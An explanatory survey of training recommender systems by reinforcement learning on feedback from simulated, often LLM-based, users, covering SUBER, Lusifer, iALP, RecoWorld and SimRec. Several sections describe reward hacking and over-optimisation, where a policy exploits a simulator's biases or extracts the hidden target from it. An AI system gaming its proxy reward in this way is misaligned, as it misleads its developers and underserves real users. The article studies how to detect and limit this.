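# Training recommender systems on feedback from simulated users: methods, evidence and the risk of optimising against a simulator

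## Why recommenders are trained on simulated users

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as films, songs, products or news stories, to show a person. Most recommenders use a model trained on records of past behaviour to predict how a given user will react to a given item, then show the items that score highest. A recommender can also be built with reinforcement learning (RL), where the system makes recommendations, receives a numerical score for the reaction to each, and learns to increase the total over many rounds of trial and error.

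Training a recommender by trial and error requires feedback on each recommendation. Developers often get it from a program called a user simulator, which in recent years has often been a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. An LLM user simulator imitates a user by producing ratings, clicks, replies or a decision to leave. It costs little, and no real person has to sit through the bad recommendations made during training. The drawback is that the recommender learns to get good responses from the simulator, and real users may respond differently.

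### Five choices in one session

An imaginary short-film service suggests one film at a time, up to five in a sitting, and asks the viewer to rate each out of ten. One viewer likes thrillers but tires of them. This viewer rates the first thriller 8, a second in a row 6 and a third 4, and closes the app after three in a row. A comedy gets only a 3, but it gives the viewer a break from thrillers, so the next one gets an 8 again.

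Suppose a recommender always picks the film with the highest expected rating. It shows three thrillers, rated 8, 6 and 4, and the viewer then leaves, for a total of 18. Showing a comedy third would score 3 instead of 4, but the viewer would stay for two more thrillers, raising the total to 8 + 6 + 3 + 8 + 6 = 31. A recommender that scores each film only by its own expected rating can't find this better sequence, because the comedy's benefit comes from the films that follow it. In *RecoMind*, a project at the image-sharing company Pinterest, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) call this kind of recommender a greedy one-step model and blame it for repetitive, narrow recommendations. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems* (2021), researchers now widely agree that recommendation is better described as a sequence of decisions than as a one-off prediction.

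RL has a small vocabulary for such problems. The *state* is what the recommender knows when it chooses: here, the viewer's profile and the films shown so far, with their ratings. The *action* is the film it shows. The *reward* is the number that comes back, here the rating. A *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that leads from state to action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the session:

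G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Lower values give them less weight, and the film example uses 1, so all rewards count equally. Because viewers differ and their reactions are partly random, the goal of training is to maximise a policy's average return, which RL researchers call its value.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, use the standard reinforcement learning framing, in which the user is the environment that responds to actions and the user's past clicks make up the state. They also assume that exposure changes users' tastes. For example, someone who happens to hear one song by a singer may come to want more, and later grow bored of them.

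### What logs leave out and what live tests cost

Simulation is useful even though services already hold enormous logs of real behaviour. A log entry records the user's reaction only to the item the system showed (*Debiased Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendation Systems*, 2020). If the old policy never placed a comedy after two thrillers, the logs don't show how users react to that sequence.

Logged feedback also reflects which items the old policy showed most often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this weights each item by its reward times how often the old policy showed it. As a result, it favours the middling items and gives the best item no more weight than the worst.

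The usual fix, off-policy correction, multiplies each logged reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of making that recommendation to the old policy's. In the ten-item case, this recovers the best item. For a whole session, the correction multiplies the ratios together, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). If the new film policy would choose each of five films with probability 0.5 and the old one chose each with probability 0.05, that session gets a weight of 100,000.

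*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2021), a position paper from the advertising company Criteo, shows how wrong reweighted estimates from logged data can be. It assumes a million items, a thousand equally common user contexts, a billion logged recommendations and an old policy that experiments 1% of the time. Each context then has 10,000 experiments spread over a million items. Even if every item has a true click rate of 1%, about 100 items in each context will show one click from a single trial, and the reweighted estimate of each one's click rate will be 10,000%. Capping the weights brings the estimate below 100%, but the choice of cap then determines whether an item with one click from one trial appears to beat the system already running.

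Aouali and colleagues conclude that off-policy learning has had little practical impact. That looks too strong, because the economics survey describes a live recommender whose developers added off-policy corrections in stages and tested each stage against the one before. Logs can support reinforcement learning when the new policy stays close to the old one, but they provide little evidence about a policy that does something new.

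The direct remedy is to try the new policy on real users. Companies do this with A/B tests, live experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a system. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) call these tests the gold standard in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, but they also describe the drawbacks. Users who get a poor version have a worse experience and some leave for good, and a statistically reliable result takes many users and a long time. They studied the screen where new YouTube Music users pick favourite artists. People see it only once, so a user who gets a bad version won't see a better one later.

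An A/B test at least compares finished recommenders, whereas training one from scratch with RL would expose users to a policy that starts out close to random. The policy would need a very large number of interactions to improve, and Chen and colleagues observe that people quickly abandon a service whose recommendations look random.

A live system also cannot repeat an experiment on the same person under the same conditions, because, as Balog and Zhai (2023) note in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, using a system changes a person's state of mind. A simulator can start every trial from the same point. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) hold a user's history fixed, let the policy propose several items, and predict the user's reaction to each. The film service could use this method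 to try a comedy, a documentary and a third thriller on the same viewer at the same moment. Their training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), depends on such comparisons because it reinforces the proposals that score above their group's average.

The weakness of simulation is that a simulator fitted to logs contains no more information about unseen recommendations than the logs do. Reweighting produces an absurd estimate when evidence is missing, which makes the gap visible, but a simulator returns a plausible rating for the comedy even if no viewer ever saw one in that position. Hsu and colleagues report that models fitted to a deployed policy's data often fail to predict behaviour under a new policy, and they gathered data from several policies to reduce the problem. An LLM does add information from outside the logs, since its training text includes reviews and discussions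 of films, but only a comparison with a particular service's users can show whether that information matches their reactions.

Aouali and colleagues, who argue for simulation, describe a modest use of it and a more ambitious one. In the modest use, engineers test in a simulator whether a learning method works at all, then train the real system on real logs. In the ambitious use, they train a policy in the simulator and deploy it directly, which carries the simulator's errors into the product. Aouali and colleagues suspect that this second use is too idealistic in its pure form.

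### The two jobs of a simulator

A simulator used for training has to generate the user's next reaction, such as finishing the film or closing the app, and score, or help score, the quality of the recommendation. The reaction becomes part of the state in which the recommender makes its next choice, and the score becomes the reward.

In RecoMind one predictive model serves both purposes. It estimates the probability of each possible reaction, such as saving a video, hiding it or leaving. The predicted reactions update the state, and a weighted sum turns the probabilities into a reward:

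r = c₁P(f₁) + c₂P(f₂) + …

Here P(f₁) is the probability of the first kind of reaction and c₁ is a weight that engineers set according to how much that reaction matters. Chen and colleagues instead learn a behaviour model that imitates clicks and a reward function that estimates satisfaction. Li and colleagues allow a weighted sum of several signals, but in their experiments the reward is only the predicted rating from 1 to 5.

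A simulated user determines how a session unfolds and also supplies the reward, and errors in these two jobs have different effects. If a simulated viewer never tires of thrillers, the session continues after a real viewer would have left, and every later state is one the real session would not have reached. If the simulated viewer leaves at the right moment but rates comedies too low, the session is still realistic and only the total reward is wrong. A designer who distrusts the simulated ratings can keep the simulated reactions and take the reward from another source, such as records of what people actually chose.

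Simulated users are much older than LLMs. Balog and Zhai describe a 2011 study of a film recommender with three kinds of hand-written users: "yes-men" who accepted every recommendation, "trend-followers" who rated only the films with the highest overall ratings, and "randomizers". By then, researchers were already training spoken dialogue systems on simulated callers. Statistical simulators replaced the fixed rules with probabilities. In an example from Google's toolkit *RecSim NG* (2021), a list of numbers represents a user's interests, and the user tends to choose the item closest to those interests. The interests then shift towards the item if it proved good and away from it if it proved bad. Learned simulators, such as Chen and colleagues' simulator and Virtual-Taobao, which was built from a shopping site's records, fit the behaviour itself to data. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues' *Autonomous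 Information Seeking* (2026) surveys LLM simulators such as RecAgent and Agent4Rec, which add a written profile and a memory of earlier sessions. In environments such as SUBER, the LLM supplies the ratings from which a recommender learns.

### Training on the simulated score

J(π) is the average return that a policy π earns with real users, and Ĵ(π) is the average return it earns with simulated ones. Training searches for the policy with the highest Ĵ, but the designer wants the one with the highest J, which training never observes. Ĵ is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, the outcome the designer cares about.

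The film service now adds festival prize-winners. The real viewer gives each of them a 3, but the simulator, an LLM whose training text is full of praise for such films, gives each a 9. Its ratings for all other films match the viewer's.

| Policy | Films shown | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers only | three thrillers, then the viewer leaves | 18 | 18 |
| Comedy break | two thrillers, a comedy, two thrillers | 31 | 31 |
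| Prize-winners | five prize-winners | 45 | 15 |

Suppose training starts from thrillers only, then reaches the comedy break and later the prize-winners. The simulated return rises from 18 to 31 to 45, while the real return rises from 18 to 31 and then falls to 15, below its starting value. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) traces the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart.

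*Over-optimisation* is the part of training in which raising the proxy reward no longer raises the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) identifies it by a step in which the proxy reward, Ĵ, rises and the true reward, J, falls. *Reward hacking* is the wider term for raising the proxy by means that do not serve the true reward or that harm it. The same paper notes that an exploit may be present from the first step, or may raise the proxy without changing real quality, and that neither case shows up as a rise followed by a fall. The fall can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues cite published training runs, none of them on recommenders, in which both scores improved together until the true one collapsed.

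Checking the simulator beforehand may not reveal the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example from text generation. A model produces two ordinary outputs 49% of the time each and an odd one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the model's normal output, proxy and quality correlate at about 0.88, which most people would consider good. Optimisation still moves the model towards the odd output, which has the highest proxy score but the lowest quality. A check at the film service would miss the same kind of error if its old policy had seldom shown a prize-winner.

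Some simulator errors do no damage. A simulator that halves every real rating gives the three policies returns of 9, 15.5 and 7.5, the same order as with real viewers, so training on it still leads to the comedy break. A simulator that adds two points to every film's rating does change the order. The returns become 24, 41 and 25, and prize-winners now beat thrillers, though not the comedy break, because a longer session collects the extra points more often.

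Skalse and colleagues formalise this distinction by calling a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but never reverses a comparison. A reward that counts only the attic reverses one, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same test to the simulator's other function, modelling how the environment responds. Such a model is exploitable if it reverses the order of two policies, however accurate its predictions are on average.

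The test is strict, because the too-kind simulator fails it even though a policy fully optimised on that simulator would still choose the comedy break. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, typically the one already in use. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy recommends only thrillers, the too-kind simulator passes, since optimising on it raises the real return from 18 to 31. The simulator that overrates prize-winners fails under both definitions, and optimising on it lowers the real return from 18 to 15.

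## Language models as the whole training environment

In some training systems, one simulator generates both the user's reactions and the recommender's reward, so no real person's reaction to a recommendation can correct the reward during training. Other designs separate these tasks. In *SimRec* (2026), for example, the simulated user replies to recommendations while a separate check determines whether the right item appeared. *More Than a Score* (2026) uses simulated comments to refine a list of recommendations.

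### Ratings from a written persona

The simplest method is to tell an LLM to act as a particular person and ask it to rate a film. *SUBER* (Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, 2024) provides one environment of this kind for films and another for books. To invent each user, a program draws an age from US population figures and a hobby and a job from long lists, and an LLM writes a description around them. One such user is Emily Johnson, a 37-year-old detective who collects compact discs, likes romance and horror, and finds action films and comedies too chaotic. For training, the researchers drew each user's favourite genres from a 2018 survey of American tastes, which gave a wider spread of preferences than letting the LLM choose them.

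Each round of training has five steps:

1. SUBER selects a persona and passes the persona's details and past ratings to the recommender.
2. The recommender chooses one film from the catalogue.
3. A search through the persona's history finds the three films whose descriptions most resemble the new one, since the full history would soon outgrow the prompt.
4. The LLM receives the persona, those three films with their ratings, and the new film's plot, genres, main actors and average public rating. It answers with the rating this person would give.
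5. SUBER turns the answer into a reward and adds it to the persona's history.

*An LLM-based Recommender System Environment* (2024), the longer version of the paper, includes a sample answer in which the LLM predicts that Emily will give the romantic drama *Broken English* an 8. The LLM explains that she enjoyed *Twelve Monkeys*, "which also falls under drama and romance categories", but *Twelve Monkeys* is a science-fiction thriller. Nobody would notice such a mistake during training, because SUBER stops the LLM as soon as it has written the number.

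Step 5 can change the rating in two ways. SUBER can add random noise, which stands for drifting tastes and goes into the stored history. It can also lower the reward for films the persona has already seen:

r ← max(1, ⌊r · q^(n/Δt)⌋)

Here r is the rating, n is how many times the persona has seen the film, Δt is the time since the last viewing, and q is a number between 0 and 1. The half-brackets mean rounding down. With q = 0.5, a film rated 8 that the persona saw once, one time step ago, earns 4. If the persona saw it four time steps ago, it earns 6.

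This rule covers boredom with a film but not with a genre. The prompt lists similar films but not when the persona watched them, so a third thriller in one evening looks the same as a thriller after a month without any. Corecco and colleagues acknowledge that their users are static and leave changing interests to future work. Training on such users does little to teach a policy the comedy break from the film-service example, although effects like this are the main argument for using reinforcement learning.

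Corecco and colleagues trained four standard RL algorithms for 1.6 million steps each. DQN estimates the long-run value of recommending each film and picks the film with the highest estimate. A2C, PPO and TRPO directly adjust the policy's probability of recommending each film, and PPO and TRPO also limit how far each update can move those probabilities.

| Algorithm | Average simulated rating | Recommendations in liked genres | Recommendations in disliked genres | Personalisation |
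|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.79 | 42% | 15% | 0.00 |
| PPO | 6.91 | 44% | 15% | 0.99 |
| TRPO | 7.25 | 45% | 14% | 0.35 |
| A2C | 7.93 | 49% | 11% | 0.91 |

The personalisation scores deserve more attention than the paper gives them. On the usual definition, a score of 0 means that every user receives the same ten films, and a score near 1 means that the lists hardly overlap. DQN gave everyone the same list but came within 0.12 points of PPO, which gave nearly everyone a different one. This may be because the prompt contains each film's average public rating, so a well-reviewed film may score fairly well with any persona. Real audiences may behave the same way, but the experiment can't show whether they do, because the users at test time were again invented people played by the LLM.

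The share of films in liked genres is a slightly more independent measure, since it comes from the persona's genre labels and not from the LLM's rating. It would expose a policy that gets high ratings for films the persona dislikes. It can't show whether a real person would enjoy the films. SUBER's users are invented and have no true ratings, so the true reward doesn't exist even in principle.

The researchers did check the LLM before training on it. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and ran four tests:

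- **Genres.** Personas who love one genre and dislike all others should rate films accordingly. The LLM got 79% right.
- **Generous and harsh raters.** Personas who always rate high or always rate low should do so. It got all of these right.
- **Film series.** A persona who loved or hated the other films in a series should feel the same about the missing one. It got 67% right, against 49% when the prompt contained no history.
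- **Spread of ratings.** The simulated ratings should have the same mix of high and low scores as MovieLens, a public collection of real film ratings. The similarity was 0.78, which means that about 22% of the ratings would have to change for the two mixes to match.

GPT-4 did much better than Mistral on genres (96%) and series (98%) but worse on the spread of ratings (0.69). Following a persona closely and rating like the public are evidently different skills. Small technical choices also mattered. Asking Mistral for a rating from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 9 cut its overall score from 0.81 to 0.50, because a language model can write "10" as one unit of text or two.

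Fourteen colleagues of the researchers also judged how well simulated film ratings suited fictional characters, scoring ten ratings from each of several models on a five-point scale. GPT-4's ratings scored an average of 4.47 and Mistral's 3.80. Random ratings with justifications written by an LLM scored 2.87. None of the judges rated films on their own behalf.

*Lusifer* (Ebrat, Paradalis and Rueda, 2024) starts from real people instead. It takes the last 40 films a MovieLens user rated and gives them to an LLM in four batches of ten, in the order the user rated them. After the first batch, the LLM writes a summary of the user's tastes. After each later batch, it revises the summary and briefly explains what changed. To simulate a new rating, the LLM uses the final summary and the user's ten latest ratings to give a whole number from 1 to 5.

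In training, Lusifer would add its own simulated ratings to the user's history and revise the profile from them. The user's tastes can then change over time, which SUBER doesn't allow, but errors can also accumulate. If the LLM rates one festival prize-winner too highly, that rating enters the profile as evidence that the user likes prize-winners.

Because the people are real, Ebrat and colleagues could compare simulated ratings with recorded ones that the LLM had not seen. They report the root mean squared error (RMSE), an average error that gives large errors more weight. On a set of 100,000 MovieLens ratings, the best version of Lusifer had an RMSE of 1.19 stars and the version using GPT-4o mini had 1.57. SVD++, a conventional method that learns from patterns across many users, had an RMSE of 1.05 with the same 40 ratings per person. The correlation with real ratings was 0.26 for the best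 Lusifer version and about 0.40 for SVD++.

Ebrat and colleagues argue that Lusifer's strengths are flexibility and explanation, and that it beats most conventional methods on every measure when a user has fewer than ten earlier ratings. Their figures support the second claim for the two error measures, where only SVD++ did better, but not for correlation, where Lusifer beat only one of four methods, by 0.001.

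No recommender was trained in the Lusifer paper. It describes how an RL policy could send recommendations to the simulator and receive ratings back, but leaves the full training loop to future work. The recorded ratings therefore tested only the simulator. The RMSE of 1.19 is also weak evidence of how large the simulator's errors would be during training, because it averages over films that people chose to watch and rate. A policy in training would learn to recommend the films with the highest simulated ratings, and those may be the ones the simulator overrates most.

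### Calling the language model in advance

SUBER needs an answer from an LLM for every recommendation, which makes training slow. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered User Simulator for Recommender System*, use the LLM only before training. The team, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou and several universities, runs it over the catalogue and then simulates users with models that need less computation. Zhang and colleagues measured an inference time of 0.76 seconds for their simulator and 2.42 seconds for SUBER. They keep only short keywords from the LLM's answers, which they hoped would also reduce the damage from its false statements.

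The LLM first receives an item's name, category and attributes. It lists three reasons why a customer might like the item and three why they might not, with evidence and keywords for each. A second prompt has the LLM do the same for customer reviews, listing good points if the rating was high and bad points if it was low. The researchers then drop keywords that are very common or very rare.

Three models use this material to decide whether a user likes a recommended item:

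- The keyword model counts how many of the item's good points match those of items the user liked before, and how many of its bad points match those of items the user disliked. The larger count wins, and a tie is settled by a coin flip.
- The similarity model does much the same with meanings instead of exact words. It converts keywords into vectors and looks for the closest match among the liked and the disliked items.
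- The statistical model, SASRec, is a neural network trained on records of what users did in the past.

The reward is 1 if at least two of the three vote "like", and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Yelp user who had liked two restaurants, one of them for being child-friendly, and disliked a fast-food branch for being loud and crowded. The recommender first suggested IHOP, a chain whose keywords include "loud". The keyword and similarity models voted against it and SASRec voted for it, so the reward was 0. The recommender then suggested a bakery that shared no keywords with anything in the user's history, so the keyword model voted at random, and its vote was "like". SASRec also voted for the bakery and the similarity model voted against it, so the random vote decided the reward, which was 1.

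The reasons are easy to inspect, which is an advantage over asking an LLM for a number. Inspecting them also shows where the rules differ from how people behave. The keyword model adds up matches over every item the user has liked. If simulated likes join the history, as the paper's definition of the state suggests, each thriller the simulated viewer accepts adds matches for the next one. The simulated viewer would therefore become steadily more likely to accept thrillers, whereas the viewer in the film-service example got tired of them.

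Zhang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, TRPO, A2C and DQN on data from Yelp, an anime site, and Amazon's music, games and film categories. On Yelp, the average reward was 27.56 for DQN and 9.97 for PPO. They describe DQN as consistently the best, but A2C did better on games and anime. They tested the policies on the same simulator they had used for training.

Zhang and colleagues compared their simulator with SUBER and with KuaiSim, an earlier simulator built from logs:

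| Simulator | Average reward | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SUBER | 23.74 | 0.643 |
| KuaiSim | 25.35 | 0.658 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27.56 | 0.674 |

They conclude that the better results prove a "precise approximation to user preference". The reward column can't support this, because if the simulator needed only one "like" vote out of three, every policy would earn at least as much reward but the simulator would be no more accurate. The relevant column is AUC, which normally measures how often a model ranks an item that someone liked above one they disliked, with 0.5 for guessing. The value of 0.674 beats the alternatives, but it means that the model defining the reward misorders about one such pair in three.

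In *Large Language Model driven Policy Exploration for Recommender Systems*, Wang, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2025) use an LLM more narrowly, to spare live users the nearly random recommendations of an untrained policy. Their method, the interaction-augmented learned policy (iALP), first trains the policy on feedback from an LLM so that it starts at a reasonable level, then continues training it on other feedback.

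In the first stage, the policy proposes ten items. The program then prompts the LLM to act as a user of a music or shopping platform, gives it the items in that user's history, and has it choose the next item from the ten or answer "None". If the LLM picks an item, the reward is 1 and that item joins the history. If it answers "None", the reward is 0 and the program adds one of the ten to the history at random. The policy learns from these choices using A2C. The LLM was again Mistral 7B, which the researchers had tuned on 1,000 recorded interactions so that it would answer in the right format.

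In the second stage, the policy learns from a different source of rewards, without the LLM. Wang and colleagues warn that the pretrained policy may then get worse because of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. The policy's estimates of each item's value reflect the LLM's choices. When users respond differently, the first corrections are based on few observations and on estimates that no longer fit, so they can damage useful behaviour before the policy has learned a replacement. The researchers also worry that the policy will keep to what the LLM preferred and explore too little.

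They tried two versions of the second stage, under the name A-iALP. The first simply continues training the same policy. The second freezes the pretrained policy, π_θ, and trains a new one, π_β, beside it:

π = (1 − α)π_θ + απ_β

At the start, α is small and the old policy makes most recommendations. As training goes on, α rises to 1 and the new policy takes over. Early mistakes by the new policy therefore reach few users and can't damage the old policy.

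The users in this second stage were also simulated. Wang and colleagues fitted reward models to three public datasets: listening records from Last.fm, Amazon reviews of industrial products, and ratings of coats. They used part of each dataset for the training environment and the rest for the test environment. The table gives the total reward per session in the test environment.

| Policy | Last.fm | Amazon | Coats |
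|---|---|---|---|
| A2C trained without the LLM | 28.1 | 46.3 | 81.7 |
| Pretrained on the LLM only (iALP) | 11.2 | 25.3 | 31.2 |
| Pretrained, then trained further | 31.5 | 52.4 | 83.2 |
| Pretrained, then gradually replaced | 33.1 | 51.8 | 84.4 |

Pretraining clearly helped at the start. Before any second-stage training, iALP's return in the Last.fm environment was 5.1 per session, compared with 2.0 for the best untrained policy. The return rose to 8.8 in the first round of further training, with no sign in the figures of the early loss that the researchers feared. This is only mildly reassuring, because they were concerned about the shift from an LLM to actual users.

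In the second row of the table, a policy trained only on the LLM earned 38% to 55% as much reward as A2C trained directly on the dataset's reward models. In these environments, the LLM's preferences were a useful starting point but a poor substitute for feedback from the environment itself.

### Rewards for staying in a session

*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating whole sessions, rather than a rating or choice for a single recommendation, and rewarding the recommender for keeping people on the service. Most of its authors work at Meta, and they describe it as a blueprint.

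The simulated user goes through a list of items one at a time. For each item, the LLM writes its reasoning, chooses an action and updates a description of the user's state of mind. The actions include clicking, liking, sharing, watching for a stated number of seconds, skipping and leaving. A user who is about to leave can first explain the problem and give an instruction, such as asking for more interesting content. The recommender then produces a new list, and the session continues until the user leaves without giving another instruction.

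The main reward would be retention, meaning longer sessions and shorter gaps between them. The proposal also includes a second language model as a judge. The simulator would generate several sessions for the same user, the judge would check each against written criteria, and only those that passed would be used for training. The recommender would then learn what pleases the simulated user and passes the judge, both of which are proxies for people.

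Liu and colleagues state that they present no experimental results. The paper contains one illustration, in which GPT-4.1 plays a 30-year-old man who likes deep-sea fishing and mixed martial arts. He watches a fishing clip for 20 seconds and a fight for 30, skips a hairstyling video, watches another fight for half as long because he wants variety, and skips hairstyling again. The sequence is believable and includes some fatigue, but it doesn't show that real viewers with this profile would do the same, and nobody trained or tested a recommender on it.

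The researchers propose testing the simulator by giving human annotators the same first list, letting them take their own actions and give their own instructions, and comparing statistics for the two sets of sessions. This could check clicks and session length, but the gap between sessions would be harder to check because recruited annotators do not decide for themselves whether to return the next day. The proposed training setup also gives the recommender a second chance whenever a dissatisfied user explains what went wrong. If most real users close the app without explaining why, training will exaggerate the value of responding well to complaints.

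### One simulator as trainer and examiner

None of these studies tested its policies on real people. SUBER ran its final test on the same simulator it had used for training, as did Zhang and colleagues. Such a test can show that a learning algorithm works and that one algorithm optimises the simulated score better than another, but it can't reveal reward hacking.

Suppose the film service could have either of two audiences. The first reacts exactly as the simulator predicts and gives each festival prize-winner a 9, while the second gives each one a 3. The policy's real return is 45 with the first audience and 15 with the second. Training involves neither audience, so the learning curve, the sample sessions and the final simulated return of 45 are the same in both cases. No analysis of the simulator's results can therefore show which audience the service has.

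Testing on new simulated users can catch a policy that has memorised the personas it trained on, but not one that exploits a bias shared by every persona. If the LLM overrates prize-winners whichever persona it simulates, the new users will overrate them too.

A second model fitted to the same logs helps with some errors, such as a quirk of one neural network that another doesn't share, but not with errors that come from the logs. Suppose that only a few hundred of the service's viewers have ever watched a prize-winning film, that all of them are enthusiasts who went looking for one, and that they gave these films an average rating of 9. With no ratings of these films from anyone else, both models are likely to predict that other viewers would rate them highly too. Testing on a held-out fifth of the ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the enthusiasts gave those ratings too, so a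 policy that shows prize-winners to everyone would pass.

The practice is common in recommender research. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) evaluates its policy in an environment built from logged interactions, citing the expense of live feedback. The second stage of A-iALP has the same weakness, because reward models of the same type, fitted to parts of the same dataset, provide both the training feedback and the test. In the first stage, by contrast, the LLM provides the training feedback and a model of recorded behaviour provides the test. The large gap in returns appeared in this stage.

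The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from outside recommendation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents that use software tools to carry out a user's request, with an LLM as the user. One training run set the simulated user's temperature to 0.1, which made its replies nearly the same every time. The agent scored well with that simulator throughout training, but when GPT-4.1 played the user, the agent's scores rose and then fell. Someone relying only on the first set of scores would have kept training past the peak.

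Smaller experiments suggest the same, with less certainty. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes two agents for retail customer service, one trained with a 20-billion-parameter model as the customer and the other with a 120-billion-parameter model. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other when tested with the customer model it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. The experiment had only one training run per agent and 34 test tasks, and which customer model looked better for training also depended on when training stopped.

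A high score is also not evidence that the simulator is sound. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same tool-using agent with different simulated users, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. The most common fault was that simulated users revealed information too early, but this changed the agent's success rate by only 4 percentage points. In one set of tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users, although their own quality scores were 0.474 and 0.737. The agent was not a recommender, but these results are directly relevant to Zhang and colleagues' use of reward as a sign of accuracy.

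Lin and colleagues call the underlying failure "training on simulator artifacts" and argue that researchers should test simulators explicitly instead of assuming that they work. One remedy is to evaluate the trained system with a model that was not used in training, as *LOGIGEN* does with GPT-4.1. A drop in score under a new simulator is a strong warning, but a stable score is weaker evidence because language models learn from similar text and may share biases, such as a preference for prize-winners. Comparison with real users' behaviour is better still. *UserArena* (2026) does this for a shopping service by comparing the simulated effect of a change in ranking with the effect recorded in a live A/B test. The most accurate of eight simulators reproduced 71% of the real effect, one predicted almost no effect, and another predicted more than twice the real effect.

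## Simulated feedback with a reward taken from real behaviour

A designer can train a recommender on a simulated user's replies but reward it only for finding an item that real people chose or judged relevant. If the simulator overrates films that won festival prizes, its replies can still steer the conversation towards them, but the recommender gets no reward for showing one unless real people chose it or judged it relevant.

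This kind of reward also works without a simulated user. In *Rec-R1*, Lin, Wang and Qian (2025) trained a language model to rewrite a shopper's request before it goes to a search engine. The reward is a ranking score that rises as the right product moves up the search results. They used a fixed formula instead of a trained reward model, partly to help limit reward hacking. But the model gets only one attempt per request, so it isn't trained to respond to a shopper who rejects a suggestion. SimRec and VerRec, both from 2026, add simulated reactions to this type of reward.

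### Hiding the right item from the simulator

A simulator that sees the right item in the training data may give it away, a problem called target leakage. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, measured it in iEvaLM, a test in which an LLM that knows a film's title chats with a recommender that has to find the film. On ReDial, a collection of human conversations about films, ChatGPT's top recommendation was right 22.0% of the time. The figure fell to 14.9% when they excluded successes in which the simulated user had named the film, and to 4.4% when they also excluded those in which the title had already appeared in the human conversation that opened the test.

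Leakage inflates scores in testing, and in training it could also change what the policy learns. A recommender rewarded for finding the right film could learn to get the title out of the simulator, which would be useless with a person who has no title in mind.

Designers differ in how much information about the target item they give the simulator. *Re2A* (2026) tests recommenders with a simulator that is given the target and told to keep it private. Zhu and colleagues built a simulator that receives only the target film's attributes until the recommender succeeds. With this simulator, excluding leaks in its replies lowered ChatGPT's score only from 20.9% to 19.9%. The attributes still narrow the choice towards one film, though. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) criticises simulators built around a target because they assume that users arrive with fixed preferences, which reduces the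 conversation to a guessing game. SimRec gives its simulator only the shopper's request, without the target or a list of its attributes.

### How SimRec trains a shopping assistant

*SimRec* trains an assistant based on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. At each turn, the assistant can do one of the following, in any order:

- search the catalogue, which returns 100 products and shows the assistant short descriptions of the top 20;
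- open the full details of one product;
- read a one-sentence summary of the shopper's past purchases, if there are any;
- ask the shopper a question;
- recommend a product.

When the assistant recommends a product, the program checks it against the right answers for that request. If it matches, the session ends. Otherwise, a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, writes the shopper's reply using the request, the recent dialogue and the product just recommended. Its prompt instructs it to name one or two missing requirements.

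Because a match ends the session, the simulator comments only on products that the program has already counted as wrong. This is awkward when the request is short. Requests in ESCI, one of SimRec's two datasets, average about 22 characters, according to *Bridging Language and Items for Retrieval and Recommendation* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2024). One request is "salt gun". If the assistant recommends a good salt gun that isn't among the right answers, the simulator still has to criticise it, and may have to invent a fault.

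The reward for a session is

R = R_hit + R_ret + R_tool + R_fmt − P

and the terms are as follows:

- **R_hit** is 1 if the final recommendation is right and 0 otherwise.
- **R_ret** scores the best search of the session by NDCG, the same ranking measure that Rec-R1 uses. If there is one right product and it appears in position k, the score is 1/log₂(k + 1), so first place earns 1 and third place 0.5. A product outside the top 100 earns nothing.
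- **R_tool** is 0.03 for making at least one valid search and 0.01 each for opening a product and reading the preference summary. Repeated use earns nothing more.
- **R_fmt** is 0.01 for a recommendation in the correct format.
- **P** is a penalty of 0.05 for repeating a search after feedback, plus 0.02 for every turn beyond the fourth, up to 0.20.

Nothing in the formula depends on how pleased the simulated shopper sounds.

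SimRec uses GRPO to learn from these rewards. It runs a group of eight sessions for the same request and gives each an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes the assistant's choices more likely if the session had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. A KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference version, limits the change. Training updates only the assistant, not the simulator.

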